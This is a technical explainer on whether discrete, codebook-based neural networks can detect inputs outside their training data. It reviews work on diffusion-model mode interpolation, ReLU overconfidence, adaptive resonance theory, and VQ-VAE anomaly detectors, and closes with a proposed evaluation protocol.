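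The gaps in a continuous generator can also be found, because its output has to change quickly to cross them. Tanielian and colleagues measure how steeply the output changes around each starting vector and discard the samples where it changes most steeply. This method doesn't work for a lookup table, which has no useful slope to measure.

### Samples between clusters in diffusion models

Diffusion models have the same weakness. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow clusters around 1, 2 and 3, and had it generate 100 million numbers. Some of these fell between neighbouring clusters, where there was no training data. They call this mode interpolation (a mode is the centre of a cluster). It became rarer with more training data, more sampling steps or more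 distance between clusters. When they arranged 25 clusters in a grid, the stray samples appeared only between nearest neighbours.

Aithal and colleagues attribute this to smoothing. At each step, the network estimates which direction leads towards the data. Halfway between two clusters the correct direction flips abruptly, but the network learns a gradual change, so some samples end up in the gap between them. When they replaced the network's estimate with the exact direction, no samples landed in the gaps.

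*Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (Ashiq, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation. The researchers ran the same trained network in two ways, one that adds fresh noise at each step (DDPM) and one that doesn't (DDIM). Without the noise, more samples ended up between clusters, however many steps the sampler took. Their analysis shows that a sample first moves to the line joining its two nearest clusters and then slides along it towards one of them. Near the midpoint, the pull towards either cluster is weak, and the steps can run out before the sample arrives. In one test with nine steps left, samples got stuck if their starting distance from the midpoint was less than about 15% of the distance between the clusters. Fresh noise pushed many of them out of this region.

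Because this analysis uses the exact direction, Ashiq and colleagues conclude that mode interpolation can arise without smoothing by a network. This holds for a single sample already near the midpoint, but it probably can't explain how many interpolated samples they observed. As they note, the two samplers have the same distribution in theory, and the data have almost nothing between the clusters. Samples should therefore rarely end up there unless errors in the learned network push them there. Smoothing still seems necessary to the explanation, with the missing noise making its effects worse.

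An in-between sample isn't always a mistake. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) cites work that deliberately guided a diffusion model to produce blends of attributes absent from its training data. Examples may be missing from the data because they are impossible, or only because no one collected them.

### Warnings in the sampling path

A diffusion model predicts the finished sample at every step. Aithal and colleagues found that these predictions settle for ordinary samples but keep moving for samples between clusters. Their warning score is the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean, over a chosen range of steps. Four consecutive predictions of 1.02, 1.01, 1.00 and 1.01 give a score of 0.00005, while 1.2, 1.7, 1.4 and 1.6 give 0.037.

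They tested the score on the two sets of clusters and on two sets of pictures. Pictures in the first set could contain a triangle in the left column, a square in the middle and a pentagon on the right, and each shape was present half the time. The model sometimes drew two squares, which no training picture contained. The second set was 5,000 photographs of hands, and after training on them the model drew some hands with missing or extra fingers.

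| Training data | Faulty samples caught | Good samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three clusters of numbers | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Simple shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

These are good results for a score that needs no separate network, but about half of the filter's warnings on the shape pictures would be false, because only about 5% of those pictures were impossible. In 1,000 pictures, the filter would catch about 48 of the 50 impossible ones and also discard about 48 of the 950 good ones.

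The score also depends on which steps it covers. Aithal and colleagues used the last 15 or 20 steps for the clusters, but a much earlier stretch for the shapes. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026) tested the score on 128 generated hands and found it highly effective with the best stretch of steps, though its performance varied on other datasets. On the hands, they got better results by estimating the number of independent directions in which the model could vary each picture. This estimate was higher for malformed hands. They explain that the model had learned directions that make no sense for a hand, such as varying the number of fingers.

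*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) reports a similar signal in world models, where errors are more likely if the predicted next state keeps changing during the second half of the steps that generate it. Diffusion language models also settle on the tokens of an answer over several steps. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) trained a detector of false answers on features such as when the model committed to each token. For the harder to detect of two kinds of false answer, its AUROC was 0.60 to 0.79, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

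Step 1 of the claim therefore needs correcting. A continuous space has no marker at its gaps, but the process that generates a sample can produce one. Aithal and colleagues' score did not require training a detector, although someone still had to choose the steps and the threshold.

### Confidence far from the training data

An unfamiliar input can also lie far outside all the clusters, and there many classifiers become more confident instead of less. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Their argument follows an input along a straight line away from the origin:

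1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input.
2. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't enter it again. After finitely many crossings, the line stays in a single region that extends to infinity.
3. In that region, each class score rises or falls at a constant rate. The score with the highest rate moves ahead of the others by an ever larger margin.
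4. The last layer turns the margin into a probability, which approaches 100%.

The proof holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have the same rates of change in a region. It would be very unusual for two classes to share these rates in a trained network. The proof doesn't apply to transformers, because their attention layers aren't piecewise linear.

Hein and colleagues also tested the effect. They took images of random noise and multiplied all the pixel values until an ordinary classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 28 for one of house numbers. Real pixels have a maximum value, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. But when the researchers forced the pixels back into the valid range, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the noise images. (Training can reduce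 this overconfidence, as *How to test whether the warning signal is real* explains.)

A continuous classifier can lose confidence far from its data if its scores depend on distance. For example, a radial basis function (RBF) network scores an input by its closeness to stored examples. Far from all of them, every score approaches zero, so Hein and colleagues prove that the network's predicted probabilities approach an even split between the classes.

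The ReLU result casts doubt on the idea that cells mark the limits of knowledge. A ReLU network has a finite number of cells and is most overconfident in the outer ones.

### What a nearest-code lookup changes

In a vector-quantised network, a cell is the set of all vectors that share a nearest code. With the codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the cell of (1, 0) contains every vector whose first entry is positive and larger than its second. This cell is an unbounded wedge, and the other two cells are also unbounded. Together the three cells cover the whole plane, so every vector is matched to a code, however far away it is. Larger codebooks can have bounded cells in the middle, but the outermost codes always have unbounded cells.

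The vector (100, 20) therefore gets the same code as (0.9, 0.2), although its distance from that code is 101 and the distance of (0.9, 0.2) is 0.22. If each code stands for a class, a linear classifier, the simplest case of the ReLU theorem, can score a class by the dot product of the vector and the class's code. An RBF classifier can score it by exp(−d²), where d is the distance from the vector to the code. The table shows each classifier's confidence in the class of (1, 0).

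| Vector | Distance to (1, 0) | Linear | Linear, after the lookup | RBF, without a lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.22 | 60% | 67% | 53% |
| (9, 2) | 8.2 | 99.9% | 67% | 33% |
| (100, 20) | 101 | almost 100% | 67% | 33% |

The lookup improves on the linear classifier by stopping confidence from growing. But confidence doesn't fall, so a user who sees 67% can't tell an ordinary input from one that lies 101 away. Only the RBF classifier, which has no codebook, has its confidence drop to 33%, the level of a pure guess.

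Rounding an input to a code removes noise, but it also removes the evidence that the input was strange. No later layer can recover that evidence, because everything computed from a code is identical for all inputs that share it.

Finite scalar quantisation loses much of this evidence before it rounds. Its squashing function, tanh, turns an entry of 3 into 0.995 and an entry of 100 into 1.000, and the layer then scales both by the same factor. A distance measured after scaling would be almost the same for both.

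### Valid codes in invalid combinations

An image usually produces many codes, so a strange picture might still have an unusual combination of them. But the codebook lists only individual codes and does not restrict how they combine.

Suppose a discrete layer describes each of the three columns in the simple-shapes pictures with one of four codes, for empty, triangle, square or pentagon. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible combinations, but the training pictures contain only eight, because each column is either empty or holds its own shape. The other 56, such as a square in every column, also consist entirely of valid codes. Aithal and colleagues' diffusion model, which uses continuous values, made this kind of mistake when it drew two well-formed squares in one picture.

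A grid of 256 positions, each holding one of 1,000 codes, has 1000²⁵⁶, or 10⁷⁶⁸, possible combinations. Even a little regularity in real images makes nearly all of these meaningless. An unrestricted choice among 1,000 codes takes about 9.97 bits. If the patterns in real images reduced this to 9 bits per position, about a tenth less, typical images would account for about one combination in 10⁷⁴. The decoder would turn any of the others into a picture too.

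Many image generators use a second network to produce codes. This network also assigns probabilities, which might help to detect strange combinations. But that would be density-based detection, which uses a graded score and a threshold and also works on continuous vectors.

Designers can also make invalid combinations detectable. The last digit of a 13-digit barcode is a check digit, calculated from the other twelve, so a scanner can reject most misread numbers. An ordinary learned codebook has no such rule. Even if it had one, the rule would only detect codes damaged after encoding. The encoder would still give an unfamiliar input, such as a glove on the scale, a valid sequence.

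### At the edges of the cells

The edges between cells may mark the limits of knowledge even if the cells don't, since a model has reason to be unsure there. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport studied what happens at such edges in *Buridan's Principle* (1984), named after the story of a donkey that starves because it can't choose between two bales of hay.

The bales are at positions 0 and 1, and a donkey that starts at either one stays there. If physical motion is continuous, the donkey's position after an hour varies continuously with its starting point. Across all the starting points from 0 to 1, that final position must therefore take every value between 0 and 1, so some starting points leave the donkey between the bales after an hour. The same argument works for a day or a year. Lamport concludes that no physical device can turn every input from a continuous range into a discrete decision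 within a fixed time.

People often propose adding an option for unclear cases, such as having a driver at a railway crossing stop whenever it is unclear whether there is time to cross. Lamport answers that the driver must then decide whether the case is unclear, which is another discrete decision about a continuous quantity. An "unknown" code would have the same problem. If it covered every vector more than 0.5 from the nearest other code, it would include a vector at 0.501 and exclude one at 0.499, though the two distances are almost the same.

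A codebook lookup still always finishes, because it compares numbers stored in memory, and a fixed rule can settle ties. Lamport explains that a computer normally reads a memory cell only once its voltage has settled into the range for 0 or the range for 1. The difficulty arises where continuous signals enter the computer, and engineers make failures there very rare by allowing a little extra time.

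The principle applies to continuous processes that must settle into one of several states in a limited number of steps. The DDIM samples that ran out of steps near a midpoint are a close parallel, and a network with attractor basins, such as Nam and colleagues', could get stuck in the same way. Ashiq and colleagues found that noise makes such cases rarer, but Lamport argues that noise can't rule them out, because a random push can also move a system towards the balance point.

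Hesitation at an edge is useful, but it only indicates that an input is near a category boundary. The donkey is stuck because both bales are equally good, not because hay is unfamiliar. In the three-code example, (0.9, 0.2) is 0.49 from the nearest edge, while (100, 20) is 57 away. A warning based on closeness to an edge would therefore rate (100, 20) as much safer, even though it is far more unusual.

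### Stores that can answer "not found"

The claim is strongest for a system that looks up exact entries, as the barcode scanner does, because such a lookup can fail. Suppose a model answered only by looking up entries in a database of fruit prices.

The meaning of a missing entry depends on how complete the store is. Under the closed-world assumption, a system treats every statement that it can't find or derive as false. This suits a railway timetable because the operator lists every train, so if none is listed at 14:10, there is none. The assumption fails for a store of general facts, where a statement may be missing because it is false, like "Limes are a kind of pear", or because it is true but nobody has entered it. The lookup returns "not found" in both cases. Under the open-world assumption, a system treats a missing statement as unknown.

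The claim about limits requires only that, so it is right for an exact store under the open-world assumption. The store has a definite boundary, and a failed lookup shows that a question lies beyond it. But this boundary separates what someone entered from what they didn't, and some entries may be wrong. If a clerk files the yellow lime under lemons, the lookup succeeds but returns the wrong price, so whether a lookup succeeds does not reveal the competence boundary.

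Requiring exact matches also prevents the store from generalising. If the scale kept its training photographs and accepted only exact matches, it would report every new photograph of a banana as "not found", because at least one pixel would differ. The warning would be correct in the narrow sense that the store has never held that photograph, but the scale would be useless because it would reject every fruit.

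To recognise a new banana, the system needs a key that stays the same across many photographs, and in practice a learned encoder has to produce it. The lookup can still be exact, but a "not found" result now means only that the key was not stored. Whether the result also indicates an unfamiliar photograph depends on how the encoder maps photographs to keys.

Suppose the encoder turns each photograph into 12 bits, which allows 4,096 keys, and 400 of these have entries. About 90% of the keys are then empty, and an object that lands on one triggers a warning. Unfamiliar objects won't necessarily trigger warnings at that rate, because the encoder doesn't assign keys at random. It assigns every object a key based on the features it learned for telling fruits apart, such as colour and shape, so a long yellow glove may get the key of a banana. The store then returns the price of bananas, and the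 exact match makes this wrong answer look reliable.

Familiar fruit can also land on an empty key. If each bit has a 1% chance of flipping when the lighting changes, the chance that at least one of the 12 flips is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

If the occupied keys were scattered at random, most of the altered keys would be empty, so about one banana in ten would trigger a false alarm. The designer could prevent this by accepting the nearest occupied key, but then the lookup would never fail.

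The designer could also train the encoder to give the same key to a wider range of photographs. This would reduce the false alarms but make a glove more likely to match a fruit. An encoder that separated inputs more finely would detect more gloves but also reject more bananas. The same trade-off arises when a language model writes the query for a database. The database can report that it has no entry for a name, but if the model writes the wrong name and that name is in the database, the lookup succeeds.

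## How to get a warning signal from a discrete model

A nearest-code lookup always returns a code, even when the nearest one is far away, so a discrete model needs something extra to give a warning. The simplest addition is to pass the quantisation distance, which the lookup normally discards, to a later step that can flag vectors such as (100, 20) in the three-code example.

Someone still has to choose the threshold. A common method is to run held-out familiar inputs through the model and pick the distance that 95% of them stay below. This sets the false-alarm rate at about 5%, but how many unfamiliar inputs the model catches depends on where the encoder puts them.

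Researchers have therefore tried other distances, as well as probabilities and reconstruction errors. Most of this work comes from anomaly detection, where a model trains only on normal examples and then has to pick out abnormal ones.

### A lookup that can reject its best match

The oldest approach builds the threshold into the lookup. Stephen Grossberg proposed adaptive resonance theory (ART) in 1976 to explain how a brain can learn new patterns without losing old ones. In 1987, he and Gail Carpenter published a working network, ART 1, which handled only binary inputs. Fuzzy ART, a 1991 version for continuous inputs, is arguably the most widely used ART model, according to *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* (Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch, 2019).

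Fuzzy ART scales the entries of every input to lie between 0 and 1, then appends one minus each entry. The point (0.8, 0.3) becomes I = (0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.7). Each category is a box, and its stored vector w holds the box's lower limits followed by one minus its upper limits. In the formulas, ∧ takes the smaller of each pair of entries, and | | adds up the entries of a vector.

1. The network ranks all categories by |I ∧ w| / (α + |w|), where α is a small positive constant.
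2. For the top category, it computes the match, |I ∧ w| / |I|.
3. If the match is at least ρ, a number called the vigilance, the category accepts the input and expands to include it.
4. If not, the network sets that category aside and tests the next one.
5. If every category fails, the network opens a new category for the input.

Suppose ρ is 0.75 and the only category covers 0.7 to 0.9 in the first entry and 0.2 to 0.4 in the second. Its stored vector is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6). |I| is 2 for any two-entry input.

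| Input | I ∧ w | Match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6) | 1.6 / 2 = 0.8 | Accepted |
| (0.95, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.05, 0.6) | 1.55 / 2 = 0.775 | Accepted |
| (0.1, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 | Rejected |

The vigilance limits the size of the boxes. With two entries, the match equals 1 minus half the combined width and height of the smallest box that would hold both the category and the input. At ρ = 0.75, the width and height can add up to at most 0.5. In the example they already add up to 0.4, so the box can grow by only 0.1 in total. Once it has expanded to include (0.95, 0.3), only 0.05 remains. A category therefore accepts inputs only from a bounded region, whereas the outermost cells of an ordinary codebook extend infinitely. Brito da Silva and colleagues identify this ability to reject a category as what distinguishes ART from methods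 such as k-means.

The user sets the vigilance, ρ, by hand. At ρ = 0.2, the category would accept (0.1, 0.9) too. Brito da Silva and colleagues concede that the vigilance is hard to choose, and that choosing it merely replaces the problem of choosing the number of clusters.

Rejection in ART was also designed for learning, so it is awkward to use as a warning. When a glove matches no existing category, the network creates one for it, and the next similar glove passes the test. A builder who wants warnings has to record each new category or switch learning off. Like an exact store, ART needs an encoder to turn photographs into useful features, and the encoder's mistakes carry over to ART.

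ARTMAP, a version of ART that learns from labels, can use vigilance to correct errors during training. If a yellow lime labeled "lime" lands in a lemon category, ARTMAP raises the vigilance until the lime no longer fits that category, then continues searching and may give the lime a category of its own. But this requires the right label, and the scale at the checkout doesn't have it, so a yellow lime that fits a lemon category there still passes without a warning.

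In *Deep ARTMAP*, Melton, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2025) stack several ART modules, each with its own vigilance. Every module receives a different transformation of the same input, and each category at one level can split into several at the next. In their example, the word "bird" covers many pictures of birds, and each picture covers several recordings of songs. Because the transformations can be any function, one module could work on features from a trained encoder while another worked on raw measurements. Melton and colleagues warn that the transformations strongly affect the categories and that choosing them may take repeated trials. They publish code but report no experiments, so it is not yet known whether the model's rejections coincide with unfamiliar inputs.

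### Distance from a summary of the training data

*A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) presents the Distance Aware Bottleneck (DAB), an addition to an otherwise ordinary deep network. It is designed so that a single pass through the network produces both an answer and a measure of how far the input lies from the training data.

DAB's encoder turns each input into a small bell-shaped probability distribution instead of a single vector. The codes are distributions too, and together they summarise the training data. The classifier never receives a code. It works from a continuous vector drawn from the encoder's distribution. The score for an input comes from four steps:

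1. The encoder produces the input's distribution.
2. The model computes the distance D from this distribution to each code. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ more.
3. It gives each code a weight proportional to π exp(−αD), where π is the share of training data that the code represents and α sets how strongly the nearest codes dominate.
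4. It averages the distances using these weights.

Suppose there are two equally common codes and α is 1. An ordinary input at distances 1 and 4 from the codes gives them weights of 0.95 and 0.05, for a score of 1.14. A strange input at distances 6 and 9 gives them the same weights, but its score is 6.14 because it is farther from both codes.

Training alternates between improving the network and moving the codes, so that most training inputs end up close to at least one code. Apostolopoulou and colleagues report AUROC and let the user choose the threshold.

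They trained DAB with ten codes on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and dogs. They tested it on two unfamiliar sets: SVHN, which shows house numbers, and CIFAR-100, which shows other everyday things and is much harder to tell from CIFAR-10. They also tested whether the score could pick out the CIFAR-10 images that the model got wrong. They compared DAB with an ensemble of five separately trained networks, which takes about five times as much computation to run.

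| AUROC for detecting | DAB | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.986 | 0.970 |
| Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.922 | 0.916 |
| The model's own errors on CIFAR-10 | 0.930 | 0.951 |

The last row is surprising because the score measures only distance from the training data. Misclassified CIFAR-10 images lay farther from the codes than correctly classified ones, though nearer than CIFAR-100 images. This may be because each code comes to represent mostly one class. An image that looks part cat and part dog would then lie some way from both codes, so its distance would also reflect how close it is to a class boundary.

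A familiarity score can therefore carry information about the limits of a model's competence, but it doesn't locate them. DAB classified 95.9% of the 10,000 test images correctly, which leaves about 410 errors. Its AUROC of 0.930 means that, on average, 7% of the correctly classified images, or about 670, score higher than a given error. A high score also doesn't show whether the picture contains an unknown object or a cat that is hard to recognize. When Apostolopoulou and colleagues checked which images lay nearest each code, they found a few cats nearest the code for dogs. If such a cat lies close to that code, it gets a low score along with the wrong label, as the yellow lime would.

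The ImageNet experiments used a different codebook for each task. The codebook for predicting errors represented only the training images that the model classified correctly, and an added loss pushed the other training images away from the codes. The codebook for detecting unfamiliar images represented all the training images. The AUROC was 0.868 for predicting errors and 0.743 for detecting the unfamiliar images in ImageNet-O. The use of two codebooks suggests that a boundary around correctly classified images is not a good substitute for a boundary around familiar ones.

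### Codes that are improbable in context

A strange image can consist entirely of ordinary codes in an unlikely combination. To catch such images, Naval Marimont and Tarroni added a second network that estimates how probable each code is at its position (*Anomaly Detection Through Latent Space Restoration Using Vector Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, 2020). They trained on 800 brain scans and 550 abdominal scans, none with known abnormalities.

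1. A VQ-VAE turns each slice of a brain scan into a 20 by 20 grid of codes, each chosen from 128.
2. The second network reads the codes in order and assigns each one a probability, given the codes before it and the slice's position in the body.
3. The model takes the negative logarithm of each probability, which is larger for less likely codes.
4. It adds up the values above 7 and ignores the rest. The total is the slice's score.

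If four codes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.03 and 0.0005, their negative logarithms are 0.9, 1.6, 3.5 and 7.6. Only the last exceeds the cut-off of 7, so the score is 7.6. Without the cut-off, hundreds of mildly unlikely codes could add up to more than a few very unlikely ones.

The method can also show where the anomaly is. It replaces every code whose value exceeds 5 with one drawn from the second network, then decodes the repaired grid. A value of 5 corresponds to a probability of 0.7%, slightly below the 0.8% of a random guess among 128 codes. The method makes 15 repaired versions of the scan and averages how far they differ from the original, giving less weight to versions that changed the picture too much. Pixels with a large difference are probably abnormal.

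On brain scans, the score detected slices with artificial anomalies with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary continuous variational autoencoder. On abdominal scans, which vary more from person to person, the AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.65. These numbers are probably too favourable, because Naval Marimont and Tarroni chose both thresholds using the same scans, which came from only four people per dataset. But the method came second for whole scans and third for individual pixels in a competition whose organisers kept the test scans secret, which is better evidence that it works.

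The method often misses anomalies that are about as bright as normal tissue. Naval Marimont and Tarroni suggest that this happens because the pixel score is the difference in brightness between the original image and the repaired one, so even a correct repair of such an anomaly gives a low score.

Another weakness is that the second network evaluates each code using only the codes before it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Local-Sensitive VQVAE and Global-Sensitive Transformers*, replaced it with a transformer that reads the whole grid at once. They trained it to restore the original codes after 10% had been swapped for random ones. On brain scans with tumours, average precision, which is high if the pixels with the highest scores belong to tumours, rose from 0.624 with a transformer that read only earlier codes to 0.757 with theirs. The change in training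 may account for part of the gain.

### Reconstructions that fail

Reconstruction-based detectors fail when a flexible autoencoder learns to copy its input, because it then rebuilds a cracked part with the crack intact. Researchers call this the "identical shortcut". In *Hierarchical Vector Quantized Transformer for Multi-class Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2023) use a codebook to block this shortcut in their model, HVQ-Trans. They reasoned that if every code stands for a normal pattern, a decoder that works from codes should rebuild the part without the crack.

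1. A pretrained network turns a picture into a 14 by 14 grid of feature vectors.
2. A transformer encoder processes the grid, and the model replaces its outputs at several layers with the nearest codes. Each type of product has its own codebooks, and a classifier chooses which to use.
3. A decoder rebuilds the original feature vectors with the help of the codes.
4. The score combines the reconstruction error with the distance between the encoder's outputs and the codes.

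Lu and colleagues showed that the codes strongly control the result. When they made the model rebuild part of a picture of a cable with the codes for a grid texture, that part came out looking like the grid.

MVTec-AD contains over 5,000 images of 15 types of product and surface. A single HVQ-Trans model covering all 15 types detected defective items with an AUROC of 0.980. HVQ-Trans did less well when the anomalies were whole classes it had never trained on. With half the CIFAR-10 classes as normal and the other half as anomalies, its average AUROC was 0.878.

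Vector quantisation doesn't reliably stop a model from copying anomalies. Naval Marimont and Tarroni found that a VQ-VAE with a large enough grid of codes could rebuild abnormal regions quite well, so they looked for improbable codes instead of reconstruction errors. A small enough piece of an anomaly may look like a piece of something normal. HVQ-Trans also loses some detail when it rebuilds normal pictures, so its detection depends on anomalies losing more.

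### Familiar parts in the wrong arrangement

HVQ-Trans replaces each patch of a picture separately, so it is better at finding a scratch than a missing or misplaced part. Sakai, Hasegawa and Koshino (2024), in *Logical Anomaly Detection with Masked Image Modeling*, distinguish structural anomalies, such as scratches and stains, from logical ones, such as a wrong combination of objects. In their tests, HVQ-Trans used by itself had an AUROC of 0.912 for structural anomalies and 0.767 for logical ones.

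Their system, LADMIM, keeps HVQ-Trans for the structural anomalies and adds a test of whether the parts belong together:

1. HVQ-Trans assigns codes to every patch of a normal training picture.
2. LADMIM hides some blocks of the picture.
3. A second transformer reads the visible patches and predicts what share of the hidden patches has each code.
4. The prediction error is the sum of the differences between the predicted and actual shares.
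5. For a new picture, LADMIM averages this error over several random masks, then adds it to the reconstruction error from HVQ-Trans after putting both on the same scale.

Suppose the transformer predicts that half of the hidden patches have the code for a screw and half have the code for the background. If the actual shares are 20% and 80%, the error is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

Predicting shares avoids penalising harmless differences. A screw in a bag can lie in many positions, so a model that had to predict the code at each position would often be wrong about a normal bag. However, two parts could swap places within the hidden region without changing the shares, and LADMIM would detect the swap only if another mask separated the two parts.

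Sakai and colleagues tested LADMIM on MVTec LOCO, which contains pictures of five products with structural and logical anomalies. Its AUROC was 0.885 for structural anomalies and 0.809 for logical ones, averaging 0.847. On logical anomalies in bags of screws, it scored only 0.581, not much better than guessing. PUAD, a method that doesn't use a codebook, averaged 0.912. LADMIM did clearly better than earlier methods that hide part of a picture and predict it, but it is not a strong detector by this benchmark's standards.

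### Codes reserved for outliers

The closest thing to an "unknown" entry in a codebook is the outlier codebook in *Robust Vector Quantized-Variational Autoencoder* (Lai, Zou and Lerman, 2022). The paper addresses a different problem, which is how to make an image generator ignore unwanted pictures in its training data. Its model has one codebook of 512 codes for normal images (inliers) and another of 256 codes for outliers.

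In the first pass through the data, every image uses the inlier codes. After each pass, the model ranks the images by reconstruction error. The worst 20% use the outlier codes in the next pass, and the rest use the inlier codes. When training ends, the model discards the outlier codes and generates new images from the inlier codes.

Lai and colleagues trained the model on pictures of faces, some of them masked. A separate classifier then counted how many of the generated faces were unmasked.

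| Masked faces in the training data | Unmasked faces from an ordinary VQ-VAE | Unmasked faces with two codebooks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48.7% | 98.4% |
| 15% | 2.3% | 94.7% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 91.8% |

These results are for generation. Lai and colleagues didn't test the model as a detector and left anomaly detection to future work. A builder could turn it into one by keeping both codebooks and issuing a warning whenever an input's nearest code is an outlier code. The detector would need no threshold in use, but the 20% cut-off would still determine what the outlier codes learn. If 5% of the training images show masks, at least three-quarters of the images sent to the outlier codes are ordinary faces. If 30% show masks, at least a third of the masked faces are sent to inlier codes.

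The outlier codes also represent only outliers that were in the training data. A model trained on masked faces might learn a code for masks, but it would still assign a picture of a cat to the nearest code, which could be an inlier code.

### Does the signal come from discreteness?

All of these methods use a finite set of codes or categories, but they each need something else to produce a warning. The last row describes how a builder might use the model of Lai and colleagues.

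| Method | What triggers the warning | What the codes or categories do |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive resonance theory | A match below the vigilance | Define the regions that the network accepts |
| DAB | A large distance from the codes | Summarise the training data |
| Improbable codes | A low probability in context | Give the second network a short list of options |
| HVQ-Trans | A large reconstruction error and distance from the codes | Make anomalies harder to copy |
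| LADMIM | A wrong prediction about hidden patches, or a large reconstruction error | Describe what the hidden patches contain |
| Reserved outlier codes | A nearest code from the outlier codebook | Separate images that the model rebuilt badly in training |

Adaptive resonance theory comes closest to having a built-in warning signal, because its architecture can reject an input. This ability comes from the vigilance parameter ρ rather than from the list of categories. With ρ = 0, the first category would accept every input. Step 3 of the claim, that a discrete model can detect when nothing on its list fits, therefore holds only once a designer has defined what counts as fitting.

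Discreteness might still make the added score more accurate. Researchers can test this with an ablation, which removes or changes one part of a system and tests the rest. For DAB, using one code instead of ten lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.922 to 0.746, while five codes gave 0.912. A summary of the training data evidently needs several centres. It also needs good training, because an earlier method with ten components, trained by gradient descent alone, scored only 0.663. Neither result depends on the model choosing a single code. DAB averages over its codes, and it could in principle measure the distance to every training image instead, but using a codebook takes much less computation.

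When improbable codes are the warning signal, most of the accuracy comes from the added probability model. Wang and colleagues removed the transformer and relied on the VQ-VAE's reconstructions, and average precision on brain tumours fell from 0.757 to 0.237. Discrete codes do have a practical advantage, because a network can assign a probability to each of 128 options more easily than it can model the probability of a long continuous vector. The comparison by Naval Marimont and Tarroni can't show how much this matters, because their continuous model had no second network to learn which combinations were normal.

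Sakai and colleagues tested discreteness more directly by changing what LADMIM's transformer had to predict. The scores in these tests are slightly higher than those in their main results.

| What the transformer predicts | AUROC, structural | AUROC, logical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code at each position | 0.907 | 0.780 | 0.839 |
| Continuous features | 0.889 | 0.834 | 0.861 |
| The share of each code | 0.903 | 0.831 | 0.866 |

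Predicting continuous features worked about as well overall as predicting the share of each code, and marginally better on the logical anomalies that LADMIM was built to find. Predicting the exact code at each position did worse on those anomalies than either. The benefit seems to come from hiding part of the image and not requiring exact positions. Codes make it easy to ignore position because a model can count them, but they have little other advantage.

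HVQ-Trans offers the best evidence that discreteness helps. Its AUROC on MVTec-AD was 0.705 without vector quantisation and 0.962 with a single quantised layer. Several layers of codes and other refinements raised it to 0.980. Rounding to a code was therefore the main thing that stopped the network from copying defects. Continuous networks can also avoid copying by other means, as UniAD did with an AUROC of 0.965. HVQ-Trans computes its score by comparing the rebuilt features with the original, unrounded ones, so it could not have produced the score from the codes alone.

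## How to test whether the warning signal is real

HVQ-Trans detected factory defects much better with codes than without them, but one benchmark can't show that codes mark the limits of what a model has learned. A convincing test has to rule out other reasons for a good score and include continuous models built for the same purpose.

### The test, step by step

1. Train a discrete and a continuous model on the same data, and adjust them until they have about the same size and the same accuracy on familiar inputs.
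2. Give both models the same kind of warning score.
3. Set each threshold on held-out familiar inputs, without using any unfamiliar ones.
4. Test on far unfamiliar inputs and on near ones, and report the two results separately.
5. Test whether the score separates the familiar inputs that the model gets wrong from those it gets right.
6. Report false alarms as well as detections, for a realistic share of unfamiliar inputs.

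If the discrete model uses its quantisation distance in step 2, the continuous model can use the distance from its encoder output to the nearest k-means centre. These centres are computed after training, and there are as many of them as the codebook has entries. If both models do equally well, the signal comes from measuring distance, and training with a codebook has added nothing.

Step 3 is easy to violate. Hein and colleagues point out that some earlier detectors used different settings for each unfamiliar test set, or trained on one of the test sets. A shop can't do this, because nobody knows in advance what customers will leave on the scale. The threshold must also be set on enough data. With 1,000 held-out inputs and a target of 5% false alarms, the true rate will typically differ from that target by about 0.7 percentage points.

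A score that depends only on the selected code also limits which false-alarm rates the builder can choose, because all inputs with the same code get the same score. If the most suspicious code covers 3% of familiar inputs and the next covers 4%, the builder can have a false-alarm rate of 3% or 7%, but not 5%.

For step 4, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls an unfamiliar source far if its inputs are at least some minimum distance from the familiar ones. Near sources resemble the familiar data in content or style. For the supermarket scale, a glove is far, while a grapefruit is near because it looks like a large lemon.

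A builder can create a near test by leaving one fruit out of training. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues call this set-up open-set recognition in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). All the photographs come from the same camera, so a detector can't succeed just by responding to a different picture format.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, then 10,000 inputs include 100 unfamiliar ones, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct.

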